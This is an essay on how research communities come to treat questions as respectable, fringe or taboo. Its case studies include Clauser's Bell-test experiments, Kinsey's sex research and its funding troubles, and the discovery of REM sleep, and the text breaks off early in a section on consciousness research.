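# How research communities decide which questions are respectable to work on

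## What makes a research question respectable

Problem choice is a researcher's decision about which question to work on. Evidence, skill and reputation all guide this decision. Working on some questions earns researchers credit from their community, in the form of citations, jobs and prizes, while working on others brings ridicule or silence. The merit of the questions only partly explains this difference.

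A question is respectable if researchers can work on it openly without losing standing, funding or chances of publication. Working on a taboo topic lowers a researcher's standing however good the work is. A fringe topic is one the field considers outside serious science. A fashionable topic attracts more effort than its expected results alone would justify.

In November 1974, Samuel Ting of MIT and Burton Richter of SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford, announced that they had separately found a new particle, the J/psi. It was the first experimental evidence for a fourth quark, a constituent of matter that theorists had predicted. Ting and Richter shared the Nobel Prize in 1976, less than two years after the announcement (*Nobel prize to Richter and Ting for discovery of J/psi*, Physics Today, 1976). That was the shortest such interval on record, according to The University Record's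 *Michigan Great Samuel C. C. Ting*.

In 1972 John Clauser and a graduate student, Stuart Freedman, published the first experimental test of Bell's theorem. Quantum mechanics predicts that two particles from a common source can stay correlated across large distances, which physicists call entanglement. Einstein suspected that each particle carries definite but hidden properties. In 1964 John Bell, a theorist at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, proved that no theory of that kind can match all the correlations of quantum mechanics if a measurement on one particle cannot affect the other. Such theories allow a value of at most 0.25 for one measure of the correlation, while quantum mechanics predicts 0.301. Clauser and Freedman counted pairs of photons for 200 hours at Berkeley and found 0.300, give or take 0.008, as Freire recounts in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (2006).

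Clauser recalled in Caltech's *Proving that Quantum Entanglement is Real* that his teachers at Columbia had told him the subject would destroy his career. One department chair doubted that the work was "real physics", writes Kaiser (2011) in *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, and worldwide citations of Bell's theorem fell by more than half in the year after the experiment. Clauser never secured a tenure-track job, according to *Recognition* (2014), a blog post by a fellow graduate student. His skill with apparatus got him a post in fusion research at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. He won a Nobel Prize in 2022.

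The comparison is imperfect because Ting and Richter's results surprised their colleagues, while Clauser's confirmed a theory that nearly everybody already believed. Kaiser notes that Clauser also graduated just as the American job market for physicists collapsed. But the warnings came before Clauser had any result, so the result cannot explain them.

### Four judgements that pass for one

The physicists who dismissed Clauser had different objections, and they seldom said which. Some thought the question unimportant. Clauser remembered the Berkeley faculty's reaction as "You got exactly what you expected, what was the point?"

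Others thought that no experiment could settle the dispute over hidden variables. In his influential 1958 textbook, Albert Messiah left it to the philosophy of science, on the grounds that observation could no longer decide it. This was reasonable at the time, since the best-known hidden-variable theory, David Bohm's, made the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics. Bell's theorem made this view out of date six years later.

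Richard Feynman objected to the experiment, telling Clauser that quantum mechanics was obviously correct and needed no further testing. People on Clauser's side also expected quantum mechanics to hold up. Abner Shimony, the philosopher and physicist who helped to design the test, put the odds at a million to one in its favour. Bell also found it hard to doubt the outcome, but he still wanted somebody to run the experiment and put "the results on record".

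Research communities also judge the person who takes up a question. When the French physicist Alain Aspect brought John Bell a plan for a stricter test of his inequality in the 1970s, Bell's first question was "Have you a permanent position?" He wanted to know whether Aspect's job was secure enough for him to be associated with the problem, though Bell himself had no doubt that the problem was important and the experiment possible.

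Reviewers can easily dismiss a question because they think a related claim is false, even when the question doesn't depend on that claim. David Gugerli, a historian of technology at ETH Zurich, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons about an application to study whether mobile-phone antennas lower the price of nearby property. The university's research commission at first wanted to reject it because nobody could prove that antennas harm health. But buyers can fear a harmless antenna, and that fear alone could lower the price.

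### The gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is anyone whose approval a piece of work needs. Work on a question needs approval from several gatekeepers, in roughly the order a researcher meets them over a career.

The researcher is the first person who can stop a question from being studied, by choosing not to spend time on it. Kaiser writes that Bell realised at twenty-one that speculating about the foundations of quantum theory might end his career before it began, and he went into nuclear and particle physics. For years he kept his interest largely to himself, according to *Entanglement and experiment, part 2* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics. Self-censorship means dropping or disguising a question before any gatekeeper has objected. It leaves historians little to count, since no grant is refused and no paper is rejected.

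A supervisor can refuse a student a thesis topic and, later, a letter of recommendation. Bell offered Rudolf Peierls, his supervisor at Birmingham, a talk on either quantum foundations or accelerators, and Peierls picked accelerators. According to Physics Today's *Physics Nobel honors foundational quantum entanglement experiments* (2022), Clauser's adviser and other professors told him to stick to a mainstream topic if he wanted a job in physics. He wrote his thesis in astrophysics. Departments differ, though. Richard Holt, who prepared a rival experiment for his doctorate at Harvard, told Freire that he had met no stigma there, only a lack of interest.

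Hiring committees have the most power to keep young researchers off a question, because they can deny them a salary. Clauser hurt his chances by lecturing on Bell's theorem when he applied for jobs. His thesis on radio astronomy got him to Berkeley, where his sponsor, the laser pioneer Charles Townes, let him spend half his time on an experimental test of the theorem. Shimony risked less because he could earn his living as a philosopher.

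Grant panels can withhold money and equipment. In his first grant application, Edward Fry, a new assistant professor at Texas A&M University, asked the National Science Foundation to pay for a Bell test. He told Freire that the reviewers "did not argue about the physics" but mainly said that the foundation should not waste money on fruitless pursuits. Fry later applied to Research Corporation with a letter of support from the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner. This time he presented the test as one of several uses for a technique that could also measure the lifetimes of excited atoms. The experiment went ahead, and in 1976 he published a clear result from 80 minutes of data.

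Journals that reject a paper deny the researcher readers and a line on a CV. Journals were not Clauser's main obstacle, since *Physical Review Letters* printed the 1972 result. But Bell's theorem had appeared in an obscure new journal, and part of the later debate ran in *Epistemological Letters*, a mimeographed newsletter without ordinary refereeing.

Outside the profession, hostile publicity can distress researchers, and governments can withhold money or permission. The sex researcher Alfred Kinsey lost his grant because of political pressure, and some countries ban cloning outright. The Fribourg psycholinguist Pascal Gygax told Horizons that his book on masculine word forms had brought him more insults than he had ever received in seventeen years on the subject. The magazine raises the concern that such rows especially deter young researchers, who then drop their questions before these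 face the other kinds of screening.

### How a topic loses standing

A topic gives moral offence when people think it indecent or dangerous to study. Horizons reports that in 2020 people in the German Educational Research Association still called sexual violence against children a "dirty" subject. Critics consider it dangerous to study solar radiation management, the proposal to cool the planet by reducing the sunlight that reaches it. Some scientists want to ban the research as well as the technology, because a seemingly simple fix could weaken the will to cut emissions. They may be right, so moral offence can be a good reason to leave a question alone. The Austrian historian of science Ulrike Felt uses the word taboo only for what people leave unsaid, which excludes topics that set off a public row. Harm to the researcher is a looser test of taboo and is easier to observe.

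Association with cranks damages the reputation of research, as it did with the antenna study. Bell warned Aspect that most physicists thought the whole subject was for crackpots. Once enough eccentrics have taken up a question, a sound researcher who works on it looks like one of them to people who don't know the work well.

A question lacks a method when nobody can say what observation would settle it. Behaviourist psychologists gave this reason for excluding consciousness from laboratory research. It is the best reason to neglect a question, but it can stop being true without anyone noticing. Bell supplied a test for hidden variables in 1964, but no physicist wrote to him about it until Clauser did more than four years later.

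Researchers avoid other topics simply because they seem dull. Historians of technology rarely study bicycles or corrugated iron, Gugerli says, because "they're just not sexy". A topic often comes to seem dull when a rival approach succeeds. According to the Bern historian Pascal Germann, research into the social conditions of disease came to look obsolete after the discovery in the late nineteenth century that microbes cause infectious disease, even though better conditions were the main reason deaths from tuberculosis fell. Germann thinks paradigms and political contexts exclude far more topics than taboos do.

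### Boundary-work and undone science

Physicists dismissed hidden variables as philosophy. Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, called Bohm's hidden-variable theory "artificial metaphysics". The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) named this kind of argument "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Scientists do boundary-work when they attribute selected characteristics to science to draw a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Gieryn asked what scientists use the distinction between science and non-science for, whereas philosophers had long searched, without agreement, for a property that all science has and nothing else has.

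Scientists can use descriptions of science to win authority from another profession. The physicist John Tyndall, campaigning for public support in Victorian England, described science as empirical and useful when he contrasted it with religion. When he contrasted it with engineering, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science has all of these traits and Tyndall chose the ones that suited each contrast.

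Scientists also use boundary-work to expel rivals who call themselves scientists. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh held that the brain consists of separate organs for separate faculties, and that bumps on the skull reveal the organs' size. Critics accused them of having religious ambitions, proposing theories too vague to test and appealing to the public over the heads of experts. When the philosopher William Hamilton produced measurements that contradicted George Combe, the leading local phrenologist, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Combe lost the dispute, and Edinburgh University denied him its chair of logic. The School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely allowed debate on the subject. Meanwhile, physiological psychologists adopted some of phrenology's ideas without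 accepting Combe as a fellow scientist.

The phrenologist George Combe compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists who opposed him had reputations and posts to protect, but they were also right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character. So boundary-work, the effort to exclude rivals from science, doesn't prove that a community has made a mistake. It gives an observer reason to look for vested interests, but the observer has to examine the merits separately.

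Scientists also draw boundaries against governments. In August 1982 the US Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics meeting because scientists from the Soviet bloc would be in the audience. A National Academy of Sciences panel on such controls argued that university research was basic science that leaked little of military value, and that American technology depended on it. In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn examined more disputes, including cold fusion, and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science.

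In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use "undone science" for research that social movements or other civic groups think would benefit the public, but that nobody has funded or finished. One of their cases is a dispute over chlorine around the Great Lakes. Regulators and industry assessed chlorinated chemicals one at a time. Campaigners argued that this testing could never catch up because there were at least tens of thousands of these chemicals, and they wanted research on alternatives to chlorine. Frickel and colleagues contrast undone science with "negative knowledge", which people judge dangerous or not worth pursuing. They observe that the same gap can be undone science to a campaigner and negative knowledge to a research community. Researchers who do complete such work may lose credibility for it.

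Cost alone can keep a question from being studied. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on civic groups in research policy, gives the example of rare diseases, which medical and pharmaceutical researchers long neglected until patients' associations drew attention to them. Movements can also stop research, as interviews with scientists who feared animal-rights activists indicate. The concept of undone science depends on a movement to identify the missing research, so it cannot cover every question that a community is wrong to avoid, such as the testing of Bell's theorem, which no campaign ever demanded.

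### Why some filtering is necessary

Time and money are limited, and most strange ideas fail. In *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour*, Martin (1978) describes what happened to a school student's letter proposing heat as a measure of time. The head of a physics school sent it to a professor, and it then went to a senior postgraduate with the note "If you feel kind, answer; otherwise hurl it away." A beginner in the same office finally replied. Martin concedes that nobody could give every such idea long attention, but he doubts that lack of time explains the contempt, since scientists spend a great deal of time trying to interest the public in science. He suspects that they want newcomers to enter only through official channels, though he gives no count of letters or hours to support this.

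His evidence about established researchers is better. In 1970 Paul Crutzen proposed that oxides of nitrogen reduce ozone in the stratosphere, and his paper attracted little attention. A year later, when the US government was about to decide whether to support a supersonic airliner, Harold Johnston published on the same topic and added that the exhaust of such aircraft might therefore deplete the ozone. Johnston's paper caused intense controversy. Several critics also attacked the underlying chemistry, which few people had objected to when only Crutzen was proposing it.

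The Bell experiments also offer an argument for caution. Holt and his supervisor at Harvard, Francis Pipkin, measured 0.216 where quantum mechanics predicted 0.266. They could find no error, but they distrusted the result, largely because quantum mechanics had succeeded everywhere else, and they never published it. Clauser then repeated the experiment and got a result that agreed with quantum mechanics. He and Shimony suspected that stresses in a glass bulb had caused the Harvard discrepancy. Anyone who had tried to rebuild physics on the Harvard result would have wasted years. The sceptics were right to expect quantum mechanics to hold, but wrong to discourage others from testing it on those grounds.

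A question is wrongly neglected if one more researcher would contribute more to it than to a crowded area, and if researchers avoid it for reasons other than its merit. Both conditions are needed, because an unpopular topic may also have little left to find. Bell tests met both conditions in 1969. Clauser built his apparatus mostly from leftover parts, and the work on entanglement that followed underlies programmes such as the $1.28 billion US National Quantum Initiative. But this judgement is made in hindsight, and people remember Clauser partly because the work turned out to matter.

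AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Researchers in neighbouring fields once dismissed it, but it has since gained respect. Within the field, some topics are now fashionable and others are avoided, and nobody yet knows how valuable any of them will prove.

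## Sex research and sleep research: one topic scandalous, the other thought dull

In the 1930s few American scientists studied either human sexual behaviour or sleep. Many people thought it indecent to ask about sex, while most physiologists thought that a sleeping brain did nothing worth recording. By the mid-1950s researchers in both fields had collected data that contradicted common beliefs. Sleep researchers went on to found clinics, a journal and a medical specialty, but Alfred Kinsey, the best-known sex researcher, lost his main grant in 1954.

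### A committee for the problems of sex

In 1922 the US National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up the Committee for Research in Problems of Sex within its Division of Medical Sciences. Most of the money came from the Rockefellers, at first through the Bureau of Social Hygiene, which they had created, and from the early 1930s through the Rockefeller Foundation. The National Academy of Sciences' archive guide *Committee for Research in Problems of Sex, 1920-1965* shows that some early plans concerned people, including a 1923 proposal for a Boston centre for human sex problems. The committee also kept files on a study of marriage by the psychiatrist G. V. Hamilton.

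But most of the grantees were biologists. One was Edgar Allen, whose experiments on rodents in the 1920s helped to identify oestrogen, the first known female sex hormone. Others studied the mating behaviour of apes or the pituitary gland, which controls the ovaries and testes.

Funding animal research helped the committee avoid scandal. Experimenters could remove a rat's ovaries without asking anyone about their private life, and they could publish the results as endocrinology, the study of hormones. Doctors could also see a use for the work. The Rockefeller Archive Center calls the committee's early choices conservative because its members usually preferred animal studies to human ones. Caution may not have been their only motive, since hormone experiments also gave clearer results than questionnaires. Charles Huggins, a grantee in the 1940s, later won a Nobel Prize for treating prostate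 cancer with hormones.

### Kinsey's grants and Gregg's letter

Alfred Kinsey was an entomologist who studied wasps at Indiana University. In the late 1930s he agreed to teach a course on marriage, and he soon switched to studying human sexual behavior. The National Research Council's Committee for Research in Problems of Sex awarded him $1,600 in 1941. By 1947 he was getting $40,000 a year, half of what the Rockefeller Foundation gave the committee.

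The money paid for assistants who interviewed thousands of men and women about their sexual histories. Interviews began with harmless questions, such as what the person's father did for work, and gradually moved to intimate ones. George Corner, a medical researcher on the committee, sat for an interview in 1946. He was convinced that no other method could produce such complete and correct answers.

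In August 1944 Kinsey wrote to Alan Gregg, the foundation's director of medical sciences, that his team had faced arrest and investigation by sheriffs. He was also worried that the foundation wanted to keep its name away from his work.

Gregg replied for the Rockefeller Foundation (1944) on 8 September, explaining that it supported medical research in two ways. Sometimes its officers examined a project themselves and answered for it to the trustees. In other cases they gave a sum to a committee whose members were better judges and let it choose the projects. Kinsey's money came through a committee, so that committee deserved the credit for finding him. Kinsey could say publicly that the foundation supported the committee, but Gregg thought it unwise to leave the committee out of any announcement. He added that neither he nor the foundation had thought of "any repudiation of your work".

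This arrangement also meant that if a project caused a scandal, the foundation's officers could truthfully say they had not picked it. Gregg nevertheless seems to have been sincere. He had used the same method for a general research fund at the University of Rochester's medical school, where there was no scandal to avoid. He also wrote the introduction to Kinsey's first book on sex, though under his own name and not the foundation's.

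### Objections to the sampling

*Sexual Behavior in the Human Male* was published in 1948 by W. B. Saunders, a medical publisher little known outside the profession. It was eight hundred pages long and reached the best-seller list within weeks. Kinsey and his co-authors argued that men fall along a continuum from heterosexual to homosexual rather than into two separate groups.

Some psychiatrists thought that Kinsey, an insect specialist, lacked the expertise to study sex. Lawrence Kubie told Gregg that Kinsey did not understand the subject well enough to know what to ask. Others criticised his sample. The people who agreed to be interviewed were mostly white and college-educated, so the sample had too few religious conservatives, working-class whites and African Americans. Later critics pointed out that it also included many prisoners.

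Kinsey responded by interviewing more people. He had examined hundreds of thousands of wasps and believed that a bigger collection always gave a better result. A bigger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when people who volunteer to discuss their sex lives differ from those who refuse. The critics wanted probability sampling, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. A much smaller sample of this kind can describe the whole population if most of the people selected agree to take part.

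The foundation sent a team of statisticians to Indiana to review Kinsey's method. They agreed with him on several points, but he rejected their advice to work with smaller samples.

The statisticians had a good case. Kinsey's survey made famous a figure of 10% for homosexuality, but present estimates are closer to 1% to 4%, according to the psychiatric history *Out of DSM*. Psychiatrists of the time, however, had claimed that homosexuality was extremely rare, based on patients who had come for treatment. Kinsey at least sought out people who were not patients. His interviews are still of some use. *A Not-So-Grim Tale* used them to study how childhood family structure relates to puberty and later reproduction, because few surveys recorded both in such detail.

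### Objections to the subject

Maurice Sheehy, a monsignor who headed religious education at Catholic University, called the 1948 book the most anti-religious of its time. Others thought Kinsey was excusing sexual deviance. The foundation's leaders took these objections calmly and were more bothered by the scientific criticism. One trustee, James Dickey, wrote that the controversy was far smaller than he had expected.

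Criticism from Congress was harder to ignore. In 1952 anti-communist members began to investigate tax-exempt foundations that funded social science. In their 1954 report, which Bryn Mawr College's *The Dodd Report* summarises, the investigators singled out Kinsey's research and accused the foundations of undermining the government. They complained that specialists cared about "the production of empirical data" and very little about principles. The better data that the statisticians had wanted from Kinsey would not have satisfied these investigators, who distrusted the collecting of data itself.

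The order of events helps to separate the several possible reasons the funding stopped. In December 1948 Gregg observed that the book's royalties far exceeded the grant that had helped to produce it, and he suggested reducing the grant gradually. Kinsey sent him thirteen arguments against this, the first being that the public would take a withdrawal as a vote of no confidence. In May 1949 the board agreed to support the committee for three more years, provided that Kinsey put his royalties back into the research. So by then the clergy, the critics of the sampling and the royalties had not ended the funding.

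Kinsey published his volume on women in 1953, and it caused more outrage than the first. Members of Congress attacked it on the floor of the House. By then Gregg had become a vice president and no longer oversaw the grant. Warren Weaver, who took over from him, strongly opposed the grant, and the foundation stopped paying in 1954.

Congressional pressure and Weaver's arrival were the new factors, but they came too close together for anyone to say which mattered more. Kinsey's royalties allowed the foundation to justify ending its support without judging his work. The sampling dispute may have made his grant harder to defend, though the foundation had known about the problem for years. Kinsey searched for other backers and died in 1956 with much of his research unpublished.

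The committee continued after Kinsey's death. The Archive Center dates the end of Rockefeller money for sex research to 1954, but the National Academy of Sciences has files on Rockefeller grants to the committee up to 1961. If those files record payments, the foundation kept funding the committee's less controversial work after it stopped funding Kinsey. The committee's later grantees included the physiologist Roger Guillemin, who later won a Nobel Prize for research on hormones made in the brain.

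### Masters and Johnson

William Masters, a gynaecologist at Washington University in St. Louis, approached the subject more cautiously. He had trained under George Corner, the committee member who tried Kinsey's interview. Corner advised him to wait until he was about forty, make a name in another field first, and get the backing of a medical school. Masters spent years on hormone treatment for older women before he began laboratory studies of sex in the 1950s.

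Kinsey had interviewed people about their sexual behavior, but Masters and his colleague Virginia Johnson observed it directly, recording heart rate, breathing and muscle tension in nearly seven hundred volunteers. They published the results in 1966 as *Human Sexual Response*, using dense clinical prose and, as Kinsey had, a medical publisher.

Medicine helped them because people already allow doctors to examine their bodies and ask intimate questions. Helping couples with sexual problems gave the research a purpose that outsiders could accept. The book's technical language discouraged some readers looking for titillation, but not all of them, since it became a best-seller.

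The medical cover had limits. In 1964 Masters moved the work out of the university department into a private body, neutrally named the Reproductive Biology Research Foundation. In 1962, the year before it closed, the old sex research committee had considered a proposal to support him, but his name does not appear among its grantees. Medical cover probably also influenced what the pair studied, because a doctor can justify research on impotence more easily than research on the sexual behavior of healthy people.

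### The Kinsey Institute's money today

Kinsey founded the Institute for Sex Research in 1947. It now carries his name and remains at Indiana University. In February 2023 Lorissa Sweet, a Republican state representative, proposed an amendment to the state budget to bar the institute from using state money. Indiana Public Media (2024) reported that she cited rumours to support it. The legislature adopted the ban, which extends to loans, programmes, workspace and utilities. The pressure came from outside science, as it did with a 2003 list of disputed federal health grants.

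The ban took away little money directly. Indiana University (2023) said the institute received no appropriation of its own, although the university's general fund, which may have included state money, had paid for some of its operations. The university first planned to move those operations into a separate non-profit. On 1 March 2024, its trustees voted unanimously to keep the institute whole and separate the accounts instead, according to Indiana Public Media's *Board of Trustees votes to keep Kinsey Institute at IU* (2024).

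In January 2025 the state comptroller, Elise Nieshalla, said that the institute was still breaking the law because it occupied state property. The university said that the institute paid for its rooms and utilities with money from the IU Foundation, the university's fundraising arm. Indiana Public Media's *State comptroller pressures IU as others call for defunding over Kinsey* (2025) also gives the institute's figures for 2023, the year of the ban: about $4 million in gifts and pledges, and a 77% rise in the number of donors. The report gives no reason for the rise, but the publicity may have helped. The institute was still open in April 2026, when its director, Justin Garcia, was due to lecture at the University of Illinois on the state of sex research.

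### Why physiologists left sleep alone

Nobody in Congress objected to sleep research, but physiologists ignored it because they regarded sleep as the absence of waking. They had some evidence for this view. In 1935 the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through the upper brainstem of cats, which stopped most sensory signals from reaching the forebrain. The forebrain then produced the slow electrical waves of sleep. This suggested that a brain sleeps when it has no input to keep it awake. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov also thought that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, went quiet in sleep.

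Researchers who expected one hour of sleep to look much like another saw no reason to record a sleeper all night. Without whole-night recordings, nobody was likely to find out that the hours differed.

*The student, the professor and the birth of modern sleep research* (Lamberg, 2004) describes Nathaniel Kleitman as the first scientist to make sleep his main work. Kleitman earned his doctorate at the University of Chicago in 1923 with a study of sleep deprivation and opened a sleep laboratory there two years later. In 1938 he and a student, Bruce Richardson, spent a month in Mammoth Cave in Kentucky to find out whether people could live on a 28-hour day. Richardson, who was 23, managed it, but Kleitman, who was 43, did not. Kleitman's 1939 book, *Sleep and Wakefulness*, covered 1,434 studies, which Lamberg calls the world's entire literature on sleep.

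When Kleitman was 100, he told a meeting of sleep researchers about the obstacles he had faced. Siegel, in *A tribute to Nathaniel Kleitman*, recalls that he mentioned in particular the belief that sleep was not a proper subject for serious science. Few of his colleagues shared his interest, but he kept his post and, according to Lamberg, was chairing the physiology department by 1953. Clauser's career suffered much more than Kleitman's because he tested Bell's theorem.

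### Aserinsky's recordings

Eugene Aserinsky became Kleitman's student in 1949 because he wanted to study whole organs, and the department's other physiologists worked on cells. He was 27 and had left both college and dental school without a degree. He later called sleep "perhaps the least desirable" of the areas he had wished to pursue.

Kleitman asked Aserinsky to find out whether babies stop blinking suddenly or gradually as they fall asleep. Aserinsky could not tell a blink from a quiver of the eyelid, so he recorded all lid movements. After months of watching, he found that the babies' eyelids stayed still for about twenty minutes in each hour. He proposed to look for similar quiet periods in adults for his doctorate.

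Adults disliked having somebody lean over their faces at night, so Aserinsky needed a machine to record their eye movements. An eyeball works like a weak battery, with the front positive and the back negative. When the eye turns, the voltage on the nearby skin changes, and an electrode can detect the change. Kleitman lent him a brain-wave recorder so old that its maker had no wiring diagram for it, and a fellow student got it running. The first sleeper was Aserinsky's eight-year-old son, Armond.

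At first Aserinsky could not distinguish eye movements from random jumps of the pen, and it took him eight months to find a solution. He taped electrodes at the corners of one eye, above and below it, and on the scalp or earlobe, then compared the size and timing of the signals on two channels. Real eye movements produced a matching pattern, unlike stray electrical noise. By April 1952 he was fairly confident that sleepers' eyes sometimes moved in quick bursts.

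He and Kleitman then checked the finding in other ways:

- Aserinsky watched sleepers in dim light and saw that both eyes moved together.
- William Dement, a medical student who joined in the autumn of 1952, sat beside the sleepers with a flashlight. He told Sleep Review that Aserinsky signalled to him whenever the pens jumped, and he then shone the light and could easily see the eyes moving.
- Kleitman had not seen the movements himself, so he gave Aserinsky a home movie camera to film them.
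- Kleitman watched a whole session in person, with his daughter Esther as the sleeper.

Aserinsky thought his supervisor, Kleitman, was too suspicious. Many years later he realised that someone pretending to sleep could have produced the same trace, which is why Kleitman wanted a subject he trusted.

Sleepers' hearts beat faster and their breathing quickened during the bursts of rapid eye movement (REM), so Aserinsky began to wake people and ask whether they had been dreaming. The ten people he tested described detailed visual dreams after 20 of 27 awakenings during REM, but after only 2 of 23 when their eyes were still.

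The 1953 paper in *Science* had a small sample and put the first REM period too late in the night. Aserinsky and Kleitman reported that it came after about three hours of sleep, but it begins after about ninety minutes. Aserinsky had recorded only a few minutes of each hour to save expensive paper, so he missed most of the first REM periods, which are short. He saw no REM at all in 4 of his 26 subjects, and on at least one night Kleitman was one of the four.

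### A slow reception

The discovery did not immediately make Aserinsky respectable. Aserinsky (1987) recalled that the physiology department still thought his research had dubious merit. When he worried about his degree, the faculty reassured him that it didn't depend only on the value of the dissertation. He thought "jerky" described the eye movements more accurately, but he had chosen "rapid" so that people would not laugh. The first journal to which he sent the full paper rejected it.

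Kleitman did not expect the *Science* paper to generate much research either. When an interviewer later asked how much he had expected, he answered "none whatsoever", according to MDedge. Aserinsky, who resented sharing the authorship with him, left Chicago in 1953 to study fish in Seattle and stayed away from sleep research for about a decade.

Dement was the one who carried on. He wanted to be a psychiatrist and admired Freud, who thought of dreams as a safety valve for the mind. Dement reasoned that people with schizophrenia might lack REM sleep, and in the summer of 1953 he recorded the sleep of 17 patients and 18 medical students. The two groups had REM sleep equally often. His idea was wrong, but the recordings had let him test a speculation about dreams.

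Dement then recorded sleepers continuously through the night, and by 1955 he had divided non-REM sleep into four stages. In 1957 he and Kleitman described the normal cycle, in which REM returns about every ninety minutes and lasts longer towards morning. Dement later deprived people of REM by waking them each time it began, and found that they made up for it when he let them sleep. In 1959 the French physiologist Michel Jouvet recognised REM as a third state, distinct from ordinary sleep and waking. *’53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*, in Psychiatric News, explains that the brain is about as active in REM as in waking, while the body is nearly paralysed.

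REM turned out to be an imperfect sign of dreaming, as later experiments showed that people also dream in other stages, though less often and less vividly. By then, REM had already attracted researchers. AnimalResearch.info's *Exploring the neurobiology of sleep* describes "a mob of scientists" puzzling over REM within ten years of its discovery.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep suddenly during the day, gave doctors a reason to send patients to a sleep laboratory. Dement and Allan Rechtschaffen of Chicago found that these patients often went straight into REM sleep, whereas other people took about ninety minutes to reach it. Doctors could now look for a measurable abnormality, although *History of narcolepsy at Stanford University* notes that only about half of patients show it within fifteen minutes on a given night.

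Dement moved to Stanford in 1963 and opened what he called the world's first sleep disorders centre in 1970. He expected patients with insomnia, but most who came were too sleepy, and many of them had narcolepsy. *William Charles Dement* (Andersen and Tufik, 2020) dates the first professional organisation to 1975 and the journal *Sleep*, which Dement founded with Christian Guilleminault, to 1978.

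Other doctors were still doubtful. In the late 1980s Dement planned to announce that sleep apnoea, in which people repeatedly stop breathing while asleep, affected 20% of the population. Most specialists put the figure at about 2%, and his colleague Emmanuel Mignot warned him that people would think he was crazy (Spector 2020, *William Dement, giant in sleep medicine, dies at 91*). Dement's figure was much closer to the truth, and apnoea became the main business of sleep clinics. Yet in 2005, half a century after the discovery of REM sleep, an article in the first issue of the *Journal of Clinical Sleep Medicine* still described medicine's recognition of the specialty as recent, according to Cosmos' *Nathaniel Kleitman helps us rest easier*.

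### Did sleep become a science in 1953?

Dement divided the history of sleep research into five phases and called everything up to 1952 prehistoric. *SleepOMICS* summarizes that period as a time of "non-scientific views" about sleep. Dement had a stake in this division, since he took part in the work that began the scientific era.

Kleitman's *Sleep and wakefulness* is an obvious objection to the claim that sleep research did not exist as a field. Siegel credits the book with 4,337 references, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the revised edition he cites, from 1963, whose bibliography fills 166 pages. The 1939 edition had about a third as many references. That is still a large literature, although a bibliography that goes back as far as Aristotle can include a lot of speculation.

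Before anybody had heard of REM, physiologists had methods for studying sleep, measurements of it, and even evidence against the passive theory, which held that sleep is simply what happens when sensory input stops. The Sleep Research Society's *Classic Articles in Sleep Research* (2018) begins with an 1896 study of sleep loss, and includes Kleitman's work of 1923 and a 1935 paper by Alfred Loomis and colleagues on the brain's electrical rhythms during sleep. In 1946 Walle Nauta published experiments on rats in which damage to one part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, prevented sleep. This was evidence against the passive theory because it suggested that a particular part of the brain has to act before an animal can sleep.

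In 1953 Aserinsky showed that sleep contains at least two different states and that one of them is linked to dreams, which interested psychiatrists. Other researchers would put the beginning of the science later. The psychiatrist Anthony Kales, who opened a sleep centre in Los Angeles in 1962, recalls in *The family business* that he and Rechtschaffen thought sleep research needed standard terms "to become a science". Dement's date fits when the field became attractive, but physiologists had already been studying sleep scientifically for decades.

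### What a measurement could not do for Kinsey

Physiologists who ignored sleep thought there was nothing to discover about it. A recording could change their minds, and anyone with a similar machine could repeat the recording. Kinsey's opponents in Congress instead thought he was damaging the country's morals, and his second book, which drew on thousands more interviews, made them angrier.

The two fields also differed in the quality of their measurements. Eye movements were easy to confirm, while Kinsey's percentages depended on who had agreed to talk to him, which caused some of his trouble. Masters and Johnson used instruments to record bodily changes directly, yet they still relied on medical purposes and eventually on a private foundation. Better measurement seems to have protected them less than their standing as clinicians did, though the two effects are hard to separate.

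Sleep research, too, needed more than good measurement to grow. Aserinsky had his recordings in 1953 and still met indifference. The field grew because Dement connected the recordings to dreams when psychoanalysis was at its height, and later to patients who needed treatment. Some other topics thought dull may have had equally good measurements but nobody to make such connections, and historians are less likely to have written about them.

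Scandal did bring Kinsey a large audience, which Kleitman lacked. Royalties from his books helped pay for the research while the foundation hesitated, and the institute now covers its rent and utilities from private funds.

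## Consciousness research: a banned subject and what the ban left behind

Researchers who study consciousness use the word to mean subjective experience, such as the look of a red chair or the feeling of pain. Unlike sleep, consciousness was once a central subject for scientists, and the first experimental psychologists investigated it in the late nineteenth century. In 1902 the anatomist Charles Minot wrote in *Science* that the time had come to treat it as "a strictly biological problem", according to *Consciousness science* (2025), a review of the field. Little more than a decade later, psychologists were excluding it from their field.

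### Watson's ban and Crick's return

In 1913 John Watson, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed that psychology should study only what an outsider can observe, namely the stimuli that reach a person or animal and the responses that follow. His followers, the behaviourists, kept subjective experience out of experimental psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century. The psychologist Bernard Baars, quoted in Lau and Michel's *A socio-historical take on the meta-problem of consciousness*, wrote that anyone seriously interested in subjective experience risked "professional suicide".

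Watson was reacting to real faults. According to *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020), psychologists had begun to use consciousness to explain human behaviour in general, and Darwin's followers freely credited animals with human emotions. Nobody had a good way to check such claims.

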